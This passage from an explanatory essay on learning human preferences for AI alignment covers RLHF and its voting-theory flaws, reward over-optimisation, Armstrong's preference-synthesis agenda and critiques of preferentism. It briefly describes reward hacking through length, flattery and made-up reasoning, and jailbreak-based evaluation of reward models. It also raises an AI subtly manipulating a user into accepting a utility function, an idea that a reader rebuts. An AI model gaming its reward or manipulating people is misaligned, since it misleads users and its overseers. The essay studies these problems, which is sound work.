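Developers also use variants of this procedure. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the chatbot from the comparisons without training a separate reward model. In *best-of-N*, the chatbot writes N answers without further training, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Sometimes an AI system makes the comparisons using written principles. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned score with a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

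Researchers still describe comparisons as central, even with these checkers available. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) calls learning from human preference data the dominant route to aligning language models with human values. This is an academic description, not a developer's account of how it trained a particular model.

### Raters who want different things

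The fitting method treats all the votes as noisy readings of one set of scores, but raters may disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what the instructions asked for or the day of the week.

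In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the raters have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But the raters vote 80–20 against mentioning it, so the fitted score is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher for leaving it out.

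More votes wouldn't help, because they would still split 80–20 if the low-income students gained only 2 units. The average would then be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and leaving the grant out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in general that even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, no method can always recover the order of average utilities. Under the logistic rule, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, but here each rater is perfectly consistent, and the 80% measures only how many of them have high incomes.

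They also found that when every pair is compared equally often, the fitting method ranks answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This explains why only total wins mattered for Ana's recipes.

Borda count can rank one option above another that a majority prefers. Suppose 60% of raters comparing a chatbot's dinner suggestions rank curry first, soup second and pizza third, and the other 40% rank soup first, pizza second and curry third. Curry wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, for a total of 1.2. Soup wins 40% against curry and 100% against pizza, for a total of 1.4. The fitted scores therefore put soup first, although most raters prefer curry to soup. Without pizza, curry would come first.

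Curry's supporters can also gain by lying. If they all claim to prefer pizza to soup, soup's total falls to 0.8 and curry wins. Even if paid raters don't do this today, the incentive to do it grows with the chatbot's influence.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset of conversations. Half of its comparisons record which answer raters found more helpful and honest, and the other half record which they found more harmless. The researchers trained score functions on each half and on both together. They then gave them pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often the harmful answer got the higher score:

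| Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both together, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the researchers' method, which estimates a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests raters judged the answer by different standards. Cautious scoring ranks each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by another ranks low. The improvement came from cautious scoring, because the same method without it scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time.

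These figures describe the score functions. The researchers did not train a chatbot against each function to see how often it gave harmful answers. But the figures show that pooling two kinds of comparison lost information that each kind contained.

### When the scores reverse a unanimous preference

If the developer can choose a separate score for every answer, an answer that all the raters prefer to another gets the higher score. But separate scores don't cover new answers, so the reward model has to compute scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied *linear* rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that fitting such a reward by the logistic rule, or by many similar rules, can reverse a unanimous preference.

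The following small example is based on their construction. Four recipes differ in detail and clarity. Three raters in four like both features and give clarity twice the weight of detail. The fourth wants as little detail as possible and doesn't care about clarity. Each rater compares every pair:

| Recipe | Detail | Clarity | Value to three raters in four | Value to the fourth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
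| P | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1.65 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.00 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 0.97 |

Everyone prefers S to Q, most because it is clearer and the rest because it is less detailed. Yet Q scores higher under the best-fitting weights, which are about 0.65 for detail and 0.35 for clarity.

The raters disagree about all the other pairs, and the fit has to reproduce how they split. For example, P and Q differ only in detail, and three in four raters choose P, so detail needs a substantial positive weight. Q and S are so similar that getting their order wrong worsens the fit only slightly. A linear reward could order them correctly, because the majority's own weights would rank S above Q.

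The reversal in this example is only 0.03, and Ge and colleagues' proof also relies on two nearly identical answers. The theorem therefore shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common or serious. The researchers stress that their results are theoretical.

Their remedy, adapted from another voting rule, fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the answer that beats the most others by majority, provided that some linear reward could put it there without reversing a unanimous preference. For the four recipes, this gives the ranking P, S, Q, R. The method assumes that a linear reward can represent each rater's ranking. The researchers also proved that no rule for linear rewards is guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences if it uses only the majority's choice in each pair.

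In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) asked whether developers could keep the ordinary fitting method and still avoid reversals. They proved that reversals remain possible even with more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights.

Changing the data works better, under idealised conditions. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. Long arrows, such as the one from R to P, influence the fit more than short ones, such as the one from Q to S. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference if all the arrows have the same length and point equally often in every direction, as long as at least two raters differ. Equal coverage of directions is not enough if the lengths vary. A developer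 can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

Unanimity among thousands of raters is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reversal then gives the higher score to an answer that is worse by every principle.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals happen with real rankings. They used data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic of debate. From samples of 500 topics, they fitted one linear reward by the logistic rule and another by their own method, which penalises each majority preference that the reward gets wrong:

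| Preferences reversed | Logistic fit | Nasipuri and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Unanimous reversals occur in practice, in about one pair in 45, but the larger problem is with divided votes. However, the researchers counted reversals among the same comparisons they had used for fitting. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, a method can match the known comparisons closely and still do poorly on new statements. The table shows that the logistic fit leaves many avoidable reversals, but it does not show that the other method would make a better chatbot.

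### Near-certain preferences

Raters are almost unanimous about some answers, such as a recipe that would poison the reader. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that such strong preferences can make a preference model's other predictions unstable.

Under the logistic rule, odds multiply. Suppose raters choose recipe X over a dangerous recipe 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1. They choose recipe Y over the dangerous one 98% of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1. The odds of X over Y are then 99/49, or about 2 to 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose X over Y about 67% of the time.

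Now suppose that training gets the first figure slightly wrong, as in Xu and Kankanhalli's example:

| Learned probability of X over the dangerous recipe | Predicted probability of X over Y |
|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

(The paper prints 96% for the last prediction, but its formula gives 99.5%.) A difference of two percentage points in one probability has become almost 50 points in the other. Near certainty, a small change in probability requires a large change in score. The gap between the scores is 3.9 at 98.01% and 9.2 at 99.99%. A developer would need many comparisons with the dangerous recipe to tell 99% from 99.99%, and almost all of them would have the same result. If every rater chose X, no finite score would fit best, because a larger gap would always make the votes more probable.

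The instability comes from the formula, so it would remain even if every rater voted sincerely. Direct comparisons between X and Y keep the prediction stable. The risk is greatest when a model has to infer an everyday preference from comparisons with something everyone rejects.

### Optimising hard against a learned score

An error in a score does little harm while the score only describes answers. It matters more when a developer trains a chatbot to maximise the score. Return to Ana's three recipes, with fitted scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, and suppose these are also their real values. The chatbot initially gives each of them 33% of the time. The remaining 1% of the time it gives a fourth recipe, which is long, confident and wrong. Its real value is −2, but the reward model has seen few recipes like it and scores it at 3. As the developer lowers β, the following happens:

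| β | Share of the bad recipe | Average learned score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 8% | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 1.85 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 2.91 | −1.82 |

The learned score rises throughout. The real value rises a little at first, because training also favours the best of the three good recipes, and then collapses. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Leo Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their finding that real reward first grew with the square root of the divergence from the original model, then stalled or fell beyond some point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for DPO and related methods, so leaving out the separate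 reward model doesn't remove the problem. It links the decline to longer answers, flattery and made-up reasoning, all of which can raise a score without improving the answer.

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the raters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts, had a smaller model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get up to 300,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons and optimised against them. The gain in real reward was roughly proportional to

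√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Their theory explains the two terms by treating optimisation as a search for the best of many random answers. If the answers' values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is expected to be at most σ√(2 ln n) above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the gain can't exceed about σ√(2 ln 2M), however the developer uses the data. Limiting the divergence to K separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). The developer should therefore let K grow in line with log M, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

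The gain therefore grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

Both studies used a large model to measure reward, so the researchers could check the "real" value of every answer. But that model gives each answer one consistent score. The experiments therefore measure how well a small model can learn from a large one's choices, and leave out everything that makes people's choices harder to interpret, including disagreement between raters.

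### Learnability and faithfulness

This record is strong evidence that machines can learn the narrow, formal part of human preferences. The score function trained on helpfulness comparisons agreed with raters on 72.6% of new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Aouad and colleagues' results follow a simple law. Hanneke and colleagues worked out when learning is possible in principle if rewards mark each answer as good or bad. Their learner is given a class of candidate rules that includes the correct one, and raters tell it which answers in a sample are good.

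The *alignment dimension* measures how varied the class is. It is the length of the longest list of prompts, with two answers to each, for which every way of labelling one answer good and the other bad matches some rule in the class. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the class is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite.

For example, suppose the learner knows that raters accept either every answer shorter than some length or every answer longer than some length. For a single prompt, either the shorter or the longer answer could be the only good one. But no rule in the class makes only the shorter answer good for one prompt and only the longer answer good for another, so the dimension is 1 and the learner can succeed. A class that contains every possible rule has infinite dimension, and no finite amount of data is enough. The original model must also be able to produce good answers.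 If 20% of its answers are good, about 23 attempts are enough to get at least one good answer 99% of the time.

But this theorem assumes a single correct rule that the raters report accurately. The 72.6% likewise measures agreement with other votes from the same kind of rater. The company with the admissions chatbot could predict its raters' votes perfectly and still leave out the Pell Grant. Better prediction doesn't establish that a score reflects what people want, because that depends on who voted, how they understood the question and what their votes left out.

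The best defence of the practice comes from Lambert, who argues that it mostly doesn't aim at faithfulness in this sense. Developers use RLHF to improve specific skills, and they judge it by whether the model gets better at them. They needn't believe that a score for poems represents anyone's values. Comparisons also demand little of raters, since someone who can't write or describe a good poem may still recognise the better of two.

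Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some mathematical support for this defence. They proved that if the effects of hidden context vary in the same way for every answer, independently of each other, the fitted scores rank answers by their average utility under mild conditions. The assumption is plausible for the goldfish poems, where raters' tastes may vary in much the same way for each poem. They also point out that Borda count's insensitivity to the strength of preferences can be an advantage, because letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide would be dangerous.

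The defence is weaker for the Pell Grant, where disagreement is concentrated on one answer and correlates with income. It also depends on optimising the score only moderately, since a score that is good enough to choose between two ordinary poems may be badly wrong about the strange text that maximises it. A chatbot that advises students or refuses dangerous requests is also doing more than practising a skill.

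Developers can keep using comparisons but record who made each one and which question they were answering. They can then fit separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, or for students with different incomes. Each score represents a narrower part of human preferences that is easier to interpret. But the chatbot still has to give one answer, so someone must decide how much each score counts.

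## Combining partial preferences into a whole

Deciding how much each score counts is also a problem within one person. Ana wants a cheap dinner, a good dinner and an evening with her brother, and she can't always have all three. In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for combining one person's partial preferences at one time into a single utility function. He gave this route to safe AI at least a 10% chance of success. In a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, he described two tasks, which are finding the pieces in people's mental models and combining them. He considers the first more important, and his definition of a partial preference is part of that task. People argue more about the second, because they can easily see how they would rather combine the pieces.

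### From scattered comparisons to one function

Suppose Ana prefers to avoid a certain alley because someone might mug her there. That comparison covers only one alley. A utility function could match thousands of such comparisons and still be useless everywhere else, so Armstrong first groups similar ones and extends each group to every possible situation. Ana's fear of the alley might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere. The extended preference applies everywhere but still concerns only safety, so it can't rank two equally safe streets.

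Some concepts are hard to extend to new situations. If Ana prefers "natural" food, it isn't clear what that implies about lab-grown meat. Armstrong would look at what people usually associate with the word, such as "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", because these apply to more situations than "natural" does. How a preference extends also depends on the reason behind it. Someone who rejects genetically modified crops may object to the technique, or may distrust any redesign of a plant that thorough. Producing the same crop by selective breeding would resolve the first objection but not the second.

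The next step is to give each extended preference a weight and add them up. Armstrong expects most conflicts to leave room for compromise, since two preferences are rarely exact opposites. In his example, an altruist with murderous tendencies combines charity work with aggressive online games.

Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights, as they did for the sorting robot. Each may refer only to preferences below it in a fixed order. Otherwise "I want a simple moral system", which is itself simple, could keep increasing its own weight. A preference higher in the order doesn't always outweigh those below it, so a vague wish to live by some formal standard need not override love for a particular person. Meta-preferences may also change how preferences are combined, but may not specify the result, so Armstrong accepts "simple preferences should count for more" but rejects "the final utility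 function should be simple".

Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity separately from preferences about the world. Wanting to understand black holes, for example, is different from wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, and suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum. Suppose Ana wants to be both an honest friend and a good cook. One possible life scores 10 for honesty and 0 for cooking, and another scores 4 for each. The first has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but the second has the higher minimum, 4 to 0, so choosing by the minimum preserves both parts of her identity.

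If we combine preferences by taking the lowest score, adding a constant to one preference's scores makes it matter less, because its score is less likely to be the lowest. If we add 5 to the cooking scores, the first life has the higher minimum, 5 to 4. Armstrong suggests this for identity preferences that a person has but doesn't endorse, since it reduces their influence without deleting them.

The procedure corrects false beliefs but not bad values. If Ana wants to date someone because she thinks it will make her happy and respected, the procedure records her wishes for happiness and respect, and an AI would steer her away from the relationship if she was wrong about its effects. But if she is a bigot, the procedure gives her a bigoted utility function.

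### Why he wants a utility function

Armstrong wants to turn human preferences into a utility function, though they don't already form one and he doesn't claim that they do. He told the Future of Life Institute that he wants something that won't drift. He argues that agents with other kinds of preferences lose value pointlessly, and that the same pressure will push people towards utility functions anyway as they gain more control over their own minds. He would rather start with an adequate utility function than wait to see where the drift ends. He also says a utility function is easier to transfer between agents or situations than other kinds of goal.

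The argument from lost value is weaker than he suggests. The curry voucher example showed that Ana can avoid such losses without ranking everything, so a set of utility functions that leaves some options unranked might be stable too.

Armstrong also rejects a popular alternative, *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person revises her preferences and principles until they agree. The easiest way to reach agreement is to have very simple preferences. If many different minds end up with the same values, he says, the process has thrown away most of the detail it started with.

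### Guarding against disaster

Armstrong wants any reasonable version of the procedure to avoid terrible outcomes, even if different versions give different results. His first safeguard is to include everything the person cares about. Extending Ana's preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth might favour killing everyone, but the total also includes her strong preference against it.

Diminishing returns provide another safeguard. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between two of Ana's preferences, with weights of 3 and 1. If value grows in proportion to resources, the first preference gets all 100. If value grows with the square root of resources, the best split is 90 to 10. Suppose the first weight should have been 1.5. The best split would then have been about 69 to 31, so the mistake reduces the second preference's share from about 31 units to 10 but doesn't eliminate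 it.

Diminishing returns can't protect a preference that the learner has missed, as in the liposuction example. The two safeguards therefore depend on each other. A fragment has only the second safeguard, diminishing returns, because by definition it leaves out most preferences.

Armstrong would also slightly penalize extreme, ambiguous situations. He told the Future of Life Institute that he doesn't object to a hugely transformed future but would avoid one in which our moral categories start to break down, because a large loss seems more likely there than a large gain. Finally, people could check the finished function against concerns that don't fit the format of partial preferences, such as a fear of worlds that seem attractive but are secretly terrible.

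Nobody could compute the ideal function exactly, since it depends on millions of questions that nobody will ask. Armstrong thinks a rough approximation would still rule out most disasters. For instance, an AI might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. We can see that total loneliness would go against people's preferences, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. A reader objected that this can't help if a separate procedure produces the function and hands it to the AI. Armstrong answered that the AI itself would approximate the ideal definition. His argument therefore protects against a poor approximation but not a poor definition.

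### What could go wrong with the synthesis

Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences to all situations. A reader gave a counterexample. He valued positive conscious experiences, but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. This is an unsolved philosophical problem, and more examples of happy people wouldn't solve it. The reader thought an AI might first have to learn how people do philosophy.

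Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning is "not up to the task yet, at all". He said the problem belonged to an earlier stage, grounding concepts in the world, and added that the procedure might not need to extend partial preferences to every situation before combining them. The first reply only moves the problem, because his account of grounding relies on concepts that go together in ordinary experience, and a simulated brain may have some usual signs of consciousness and lack others. The second reply seems more promising, because a program that plans Ana's dinners can leave simulated brains unranked, although a program that might create billions of them would need to rank them.

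The procedure also requires choices that no evidence settles, including when to use a sum or a minimum, how to form the groups, and how strong a meta-preference must be to change the method. Armstrong compares himself to someone who gives a racing car four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, then lets an AI finish the design. He hopes that different starting points will lead to different but acceptable results. One reader worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong said he would give those people's ordinary preferences more weight, but that is another choice the designer makes. He has also said his greatest fear is ending up with a series of patches that looks complete only because nobody can think of another problem.

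Ana might reject the result simply because a machine tells her, "This is what you really prefer." Armstrong suggests involving her in the construction. He also wondered whether an AI with a function known to be fairly safe should subtly manipulate her into accepting it. A reader pointed out that if she found out, she would trust the AI less and resist more. Manipulating her also fits badly with an account carefully designed to keep the learner from influencing the preferences it measures.

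In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019), Charlie Steiner likes the outline more than most, but thinks too many of its parts are designed by hand. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features that people could understand, and then much larger models with hardly any such features did better. He expects something similar in value learning. He is also skeptical of using meta-preferences, because people often recommend principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

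Steiner also argues that Ana has no preferences apart from some model of her. She is a cluster of atoms, and preferences appear only when someone describes her at the right level of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. An AI that learns only to predict her may use a lower level, and represent "healthy" as a list of facts about organs. Both descriptions lead to the same recommendations today, but someone who wants to be healthy might accept becoming a cyborg, which someone who wants to keep those organs would refuse. Steiner concludes that the AI must learn to describe people as people describe each other, and that nobody yet knows how to specify this.

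So there is no hidden list of Ana's real preferences to check the AI against. Armstrong largely accepts this, and says it is partly why he speaks of *synthesising* preferences instead of learning them. He would add only that people lack *consistent* preferences, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. The lack of a hidden list matters little for narrow questions, since any sensible model of Ana will show that she prefers curry to pizza. On questions about simulated brains, sensible models may give different answers, and no further fact about Ana would show which is right.

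A commenter replied to Steiner that this is the ordinary problem of generalisation, which machine learning has to solve anyway. The system could find every reasonable way to extend the examples, construct cases where these extensions differ, and ask people about those cases. Steiner answered that "generalise" covers different tasks. A program trained to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary may handle new examples from that range and still fail on 33. Giving better answers than the flawed ones in the training data is harder still, and people's own answers to unfamiliar moral questions may be unreliable.

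### Carrying a concept into new situations

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that gaps are the hardest of the four problems with human values. For example, people may have firm views about resisting tyranny and about tolerating election results they dislike, but they may never have formed a preference about an elected leader who starts to act like a dictator.

Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name *concept extrapolation*, which he explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). For example, an AI might be trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad", and then gain the ability to change the writing. Because the expression and the word always agreed during training, the training never determined which one earned the reward. Armstrong calls this kind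 of breakdown *model splintering*. Something similar happened to agents in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right during training, so they learned to run right, and they ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

Armstrong's *technical model refinement formalism* describes a model as

M = (F, E, Q),

where F is a set of features, E a set of environments and Q a probability distribution. For a gas, the features could be pressure, volume and temperature, and Q could come from the ideal gas law. That law predicts that one mole of any gas in one litre at 300 kelvin has a pressure of about 24.9 bar. A more detailed model also includes the kind of molecule, and gives about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 for helium. One environment in the old model has become several in the new one.

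To compare the models, one translates the new probabilities back into the old features. If they match the old model's probabilities exactly, the new model is a pure refinement. If not, the old model contained errors, and one can measure their size in typical environments. A goal stated in the old features also needs translating, and there may be more than one way to do this. The old concept of "temperature", for example, corresponds to one modern concept in physics and another in the study of how hot people feel.

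The formalism can express any change of concepts, but it doesn't show which translation to choose. Armstrong told AXRP that it is easy to build examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it is hopeless, and that he wasn't sure the formalism was useful except as an aid to thinking. He thinks that how well extrapolation works for human values is mostly a question for experiments.

His team began with images. In one task, each training picture shows a zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve in each digit could also distinguish the pictures. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If the unlabelled pictures instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features would matter. So a learner can discover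 from unlabelled data which distinctions it needs to ask about. In Ana's case, a description of laboratory-grown meat could show that a food can be "traditional" or "non-polluting" without being both, before she has said anything about it.

Armstrong reported that ordinary training methods could produce the separate candidates for such pictures, and that he hoped to extend the work to reinforcement learning. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since people already know which features matter in these pictures and can choose between them. He regards asking people to choose as a stopgap. He thinks the harder task is getting the right extrapolation onto the list at all, and that most of the work is done once an AI is undecided between making videos of happy people and making people happy.

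An AI that can't ask could combine the candidates cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. The logarithm of a score falls without limit as the score approaches zero, so no candidate's score is driven to zero. Filan objected that the world constantly enters new situations, since the blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, grows almost every day. Ana's wish for a high bank balance could be extrapolated to mean that she always wants it high, or that she wants it low once the blockchain passes a certain length. Beyond that length, the two extrapolations are exact opposites, so no cautious combination can satisfy both.

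Armstrong replied that a real reversal would leave traces in what Ana says and does. Without such traces, a sudden reversal is no more likely than a sudden doubling of the wish, so the two should roughly cancel. If each gets a weight of 1%, the average strength is

0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) + 0.01 × 2 = 0.99.

The average barely moves, but only because the strange candidates started with low weights. Filan asked where those weights come from. Armstrong appealed to simplicity and to people's meta-preferences, since almost anyone would say that their values shouldn't flip for no reason. He acknowledged that using such statements as evidence requires an assumption about how they relate to values. This further normative assumption is easy to accept for bank balances, but people disagree about which differences are irrelevant to who deserves moral concern.

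### Letting people work out the rest

One of Armstrong's favourite examples of extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. People made this extrapolation themselves, through more than a century of argument. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano defends narrow learning as an approach that would leave much of the remaining work to people too, with help from AI systems.

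In Ana's decision about moving closer to her ageing mother, a narrow assistant could find flats, compare train times and arrange a trial month. It could also remind her of a worry she had mentioned and then forgotten. It would not have to decide how much duty counts against her own plans. Christiano notes that people also have broad instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or better understanding what they want. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals, and keep asking questions as circumstances change, without having to settle cases in which people's intuitions conflict.

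He also suggests using narrow preferences to improve deliberation. Many errors in reasoning presumably keep a person from doing what she is trying to do at that moment, so an assistant could correct them without knowing her deeper values. One could then define an outcome's value as the value she would assign it after long deliberation with such help. Her own thinking would extend these narrow preferences, without a formula for adding up her values.

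The argument can fail in several places. For one, the AI needs a concept of "meaningful control" that holds up in new situations. If the assistant selects every flat Ana sees and writes every summary she reads, she still makes the final choice, but it is unclear how much control she has. "Control" has then splintered, as "natural" did. Armstrong argues that this is why several methods for keeping AI obedient or limiting its effects need at least a simplified account of human preferences.

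Armstrong also worries that people who deliberate for a very long time could drift to whatever view happens to be stable. Correcting errors against short-term aims wouldn't prevent this, since each step might seem sensible to the person taking it. He mentions a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people hand over one mental task after another to machines until nothing of themselves is left, even though each handover could serve a near-term aim.

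Christiano says that the relationship between narrow learning and controlling superintelligent systems is poorly understood. His approach seems strongest while people can still recognise and reverse mistakes, because they can correct the AI as they go, whereas Armstrong's procedure must get far more right in advance. But Armstrong points out that more powerful AI will put people in situations where their judgement is less reliable, and they may not notice when that starts to happen.

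### Combine goals, not behaviours

The form of the fragments matters, whichever approach supplies them. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big piece and a small pink one in another. The best route in each case bends towards the small piece. If we average the two routes, the rat walks straight to the big piece and misses both small ones, but if we combine the goals before planning a route, it collects all three.

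To see the cost, place the rat at (0, 0), the big cheese at (4, 0), the blue piece at (2, 1) and the pink piece at (2, −1). Let the big cheese be worth 10, each small piece 3, and each unit of distance −1. For the combined goal, the results are:

| Route | Cheese | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two best routes | 10 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Best route for either original goal | 13 | 4.47 | 8.53 |
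| Best route for the combined goal | 16 | 6.47 | 9.53 |

The average is worse than either original route. Tossing a coin to choose between the two would avoid this and give a total of 8.53, but it would still never collect all three pieces.

This favours learners that infer goals over those that copy behaviour. If a program has only copied how Ana cooks when she is short of money and how she cooks for guests, it has no reliable way to cook for guests when she is short of money. If it has learned what she is trying to achieve on each occasion, it can combine the aims and make a new plan. Abel and Ho also describe work by Tasse and colleagues that, under a few assumptions, lets a designer join goals with "and", "or" and "not", as in "run the marathon and don't get injured".

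### When the pieces add up

Goals still need a common scale. A utility function's scale is arbitrary, so multiplying one fragment's values by a positive number leaves its preferences unchanged, but it can change which option wins when fragments are added. Suppose one fragment gives curry 10, soup 9 and pizza 0, and another gives an evening with Ana's brother 1 and an evening alone 0. When the values are added, soup with her brother and curry alone tie at 10. Multiplying the second fragment's values by 5 makes soup with her brother win by 14 to 10, while halving them makes curry alone win by 10 to 9.5.

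One more comparison can set the scale. If Ana finds pizza with her brother exactly as good as soup alone, his company is worth 9. Each additional fragment needs at least one such comparison. A learner could instead use the logistic rule to infer the scale from how consistently she chooses, but then subjects on which she answers carelessly would count for less.

A sum also assumes that the fragments don't interact the way Ana's main course and wine did. If her brother hates curry, the sum needs a term for the combination of dish and company. A designer has to check for new interactions when a situation separates features that used to go together.

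Even with a common scale and the right interactions, a program that has learned Ana's preferences about dinner, company and cost can choose between evenings only if they differ in those respects alone. If one plan also involves reading her brother's messages to find out what he likes to eat, the program should ask her first.

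## What preferences leave out, and the richer models proposed

If Ana says no, the program can record that she prefers an evening planned without reading her brother's messages, but not why. She may think it is wrong to read them, or she may only be afraid that he will find out. Either reason would lead her to say no tonight, but only the first would if he could never find out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that omissions like this make preference the wrong foundation for alignment.

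### From preferences to reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach, a set of four claims: that people's behaviour roughly maximises a utility or reward function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They say most alignment methods assume at least two of these claims.

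Their argument starts from how little the word "preference" conveys. It can mean a tendency to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Ana might choose crisps over an apple, enjoy them more, and still judge the apple to be the better snack. The three meanings share only the idea that one option is better than another, so philosophers would call preference a *thin* concept. *Thick* concepts, such as honesty, health and humour, both describe something and evaluate it.

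The next step is that people build their preferences from reasons, which often involve thick concepts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of decisions with three stages. For Ana's evening, these would be:

1. *Evaluate.* She rates each plan separately for honesty and for how pleasant it will be.
2. *Commensurate.* She weighs these ratings against each other as far as she can, which may leave some plans unranked.
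3. *Decide.* She picks a plan that does well in the resulting order.

People needn't go through all three stages every time, because habits can store the results of earlier decisions.

The reasons matter when circumstances change. If Ana's brother gives the program permission to read his messages, reading them is no longer dishonest, and her answer may change. A program that stored only her refusal will still avoid reading them. A designer could add his permission to the list of features, like the main course in the wine example. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many evaluative concepts are not features one can simply observe. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. This is a good argument against short lists of features, although a utility function could still take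 such judgements as inputs.

They also want to leave room for hard choices, such as choosing between a democratic country where someone risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. For this they recommend tools such as CP-nets and rewards with several components. A narrow preference model could therefore represent the result of the second stage, an order with gaps.

Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but does not address whether they are acceptable. Preferences also change over time and between contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A program with one task would follow standards for that task, while a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Under such norms, a dinner planner might refuse to read the brother's messages even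 if Ana wanted it to, because he would also have a say in the norms.

This conclusion requires more than the earlier steps, since someone could agree that people build preferences from reasons and still want an AI to satisfy those preferences. "A good assistant" is also a thick concept, and people disagree about what it involves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and do not claim to settle any one thesis. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Christiano proposed starting in roughly the same place, so they disagree mainly about how far one can go from there.

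### Conflict inside one person

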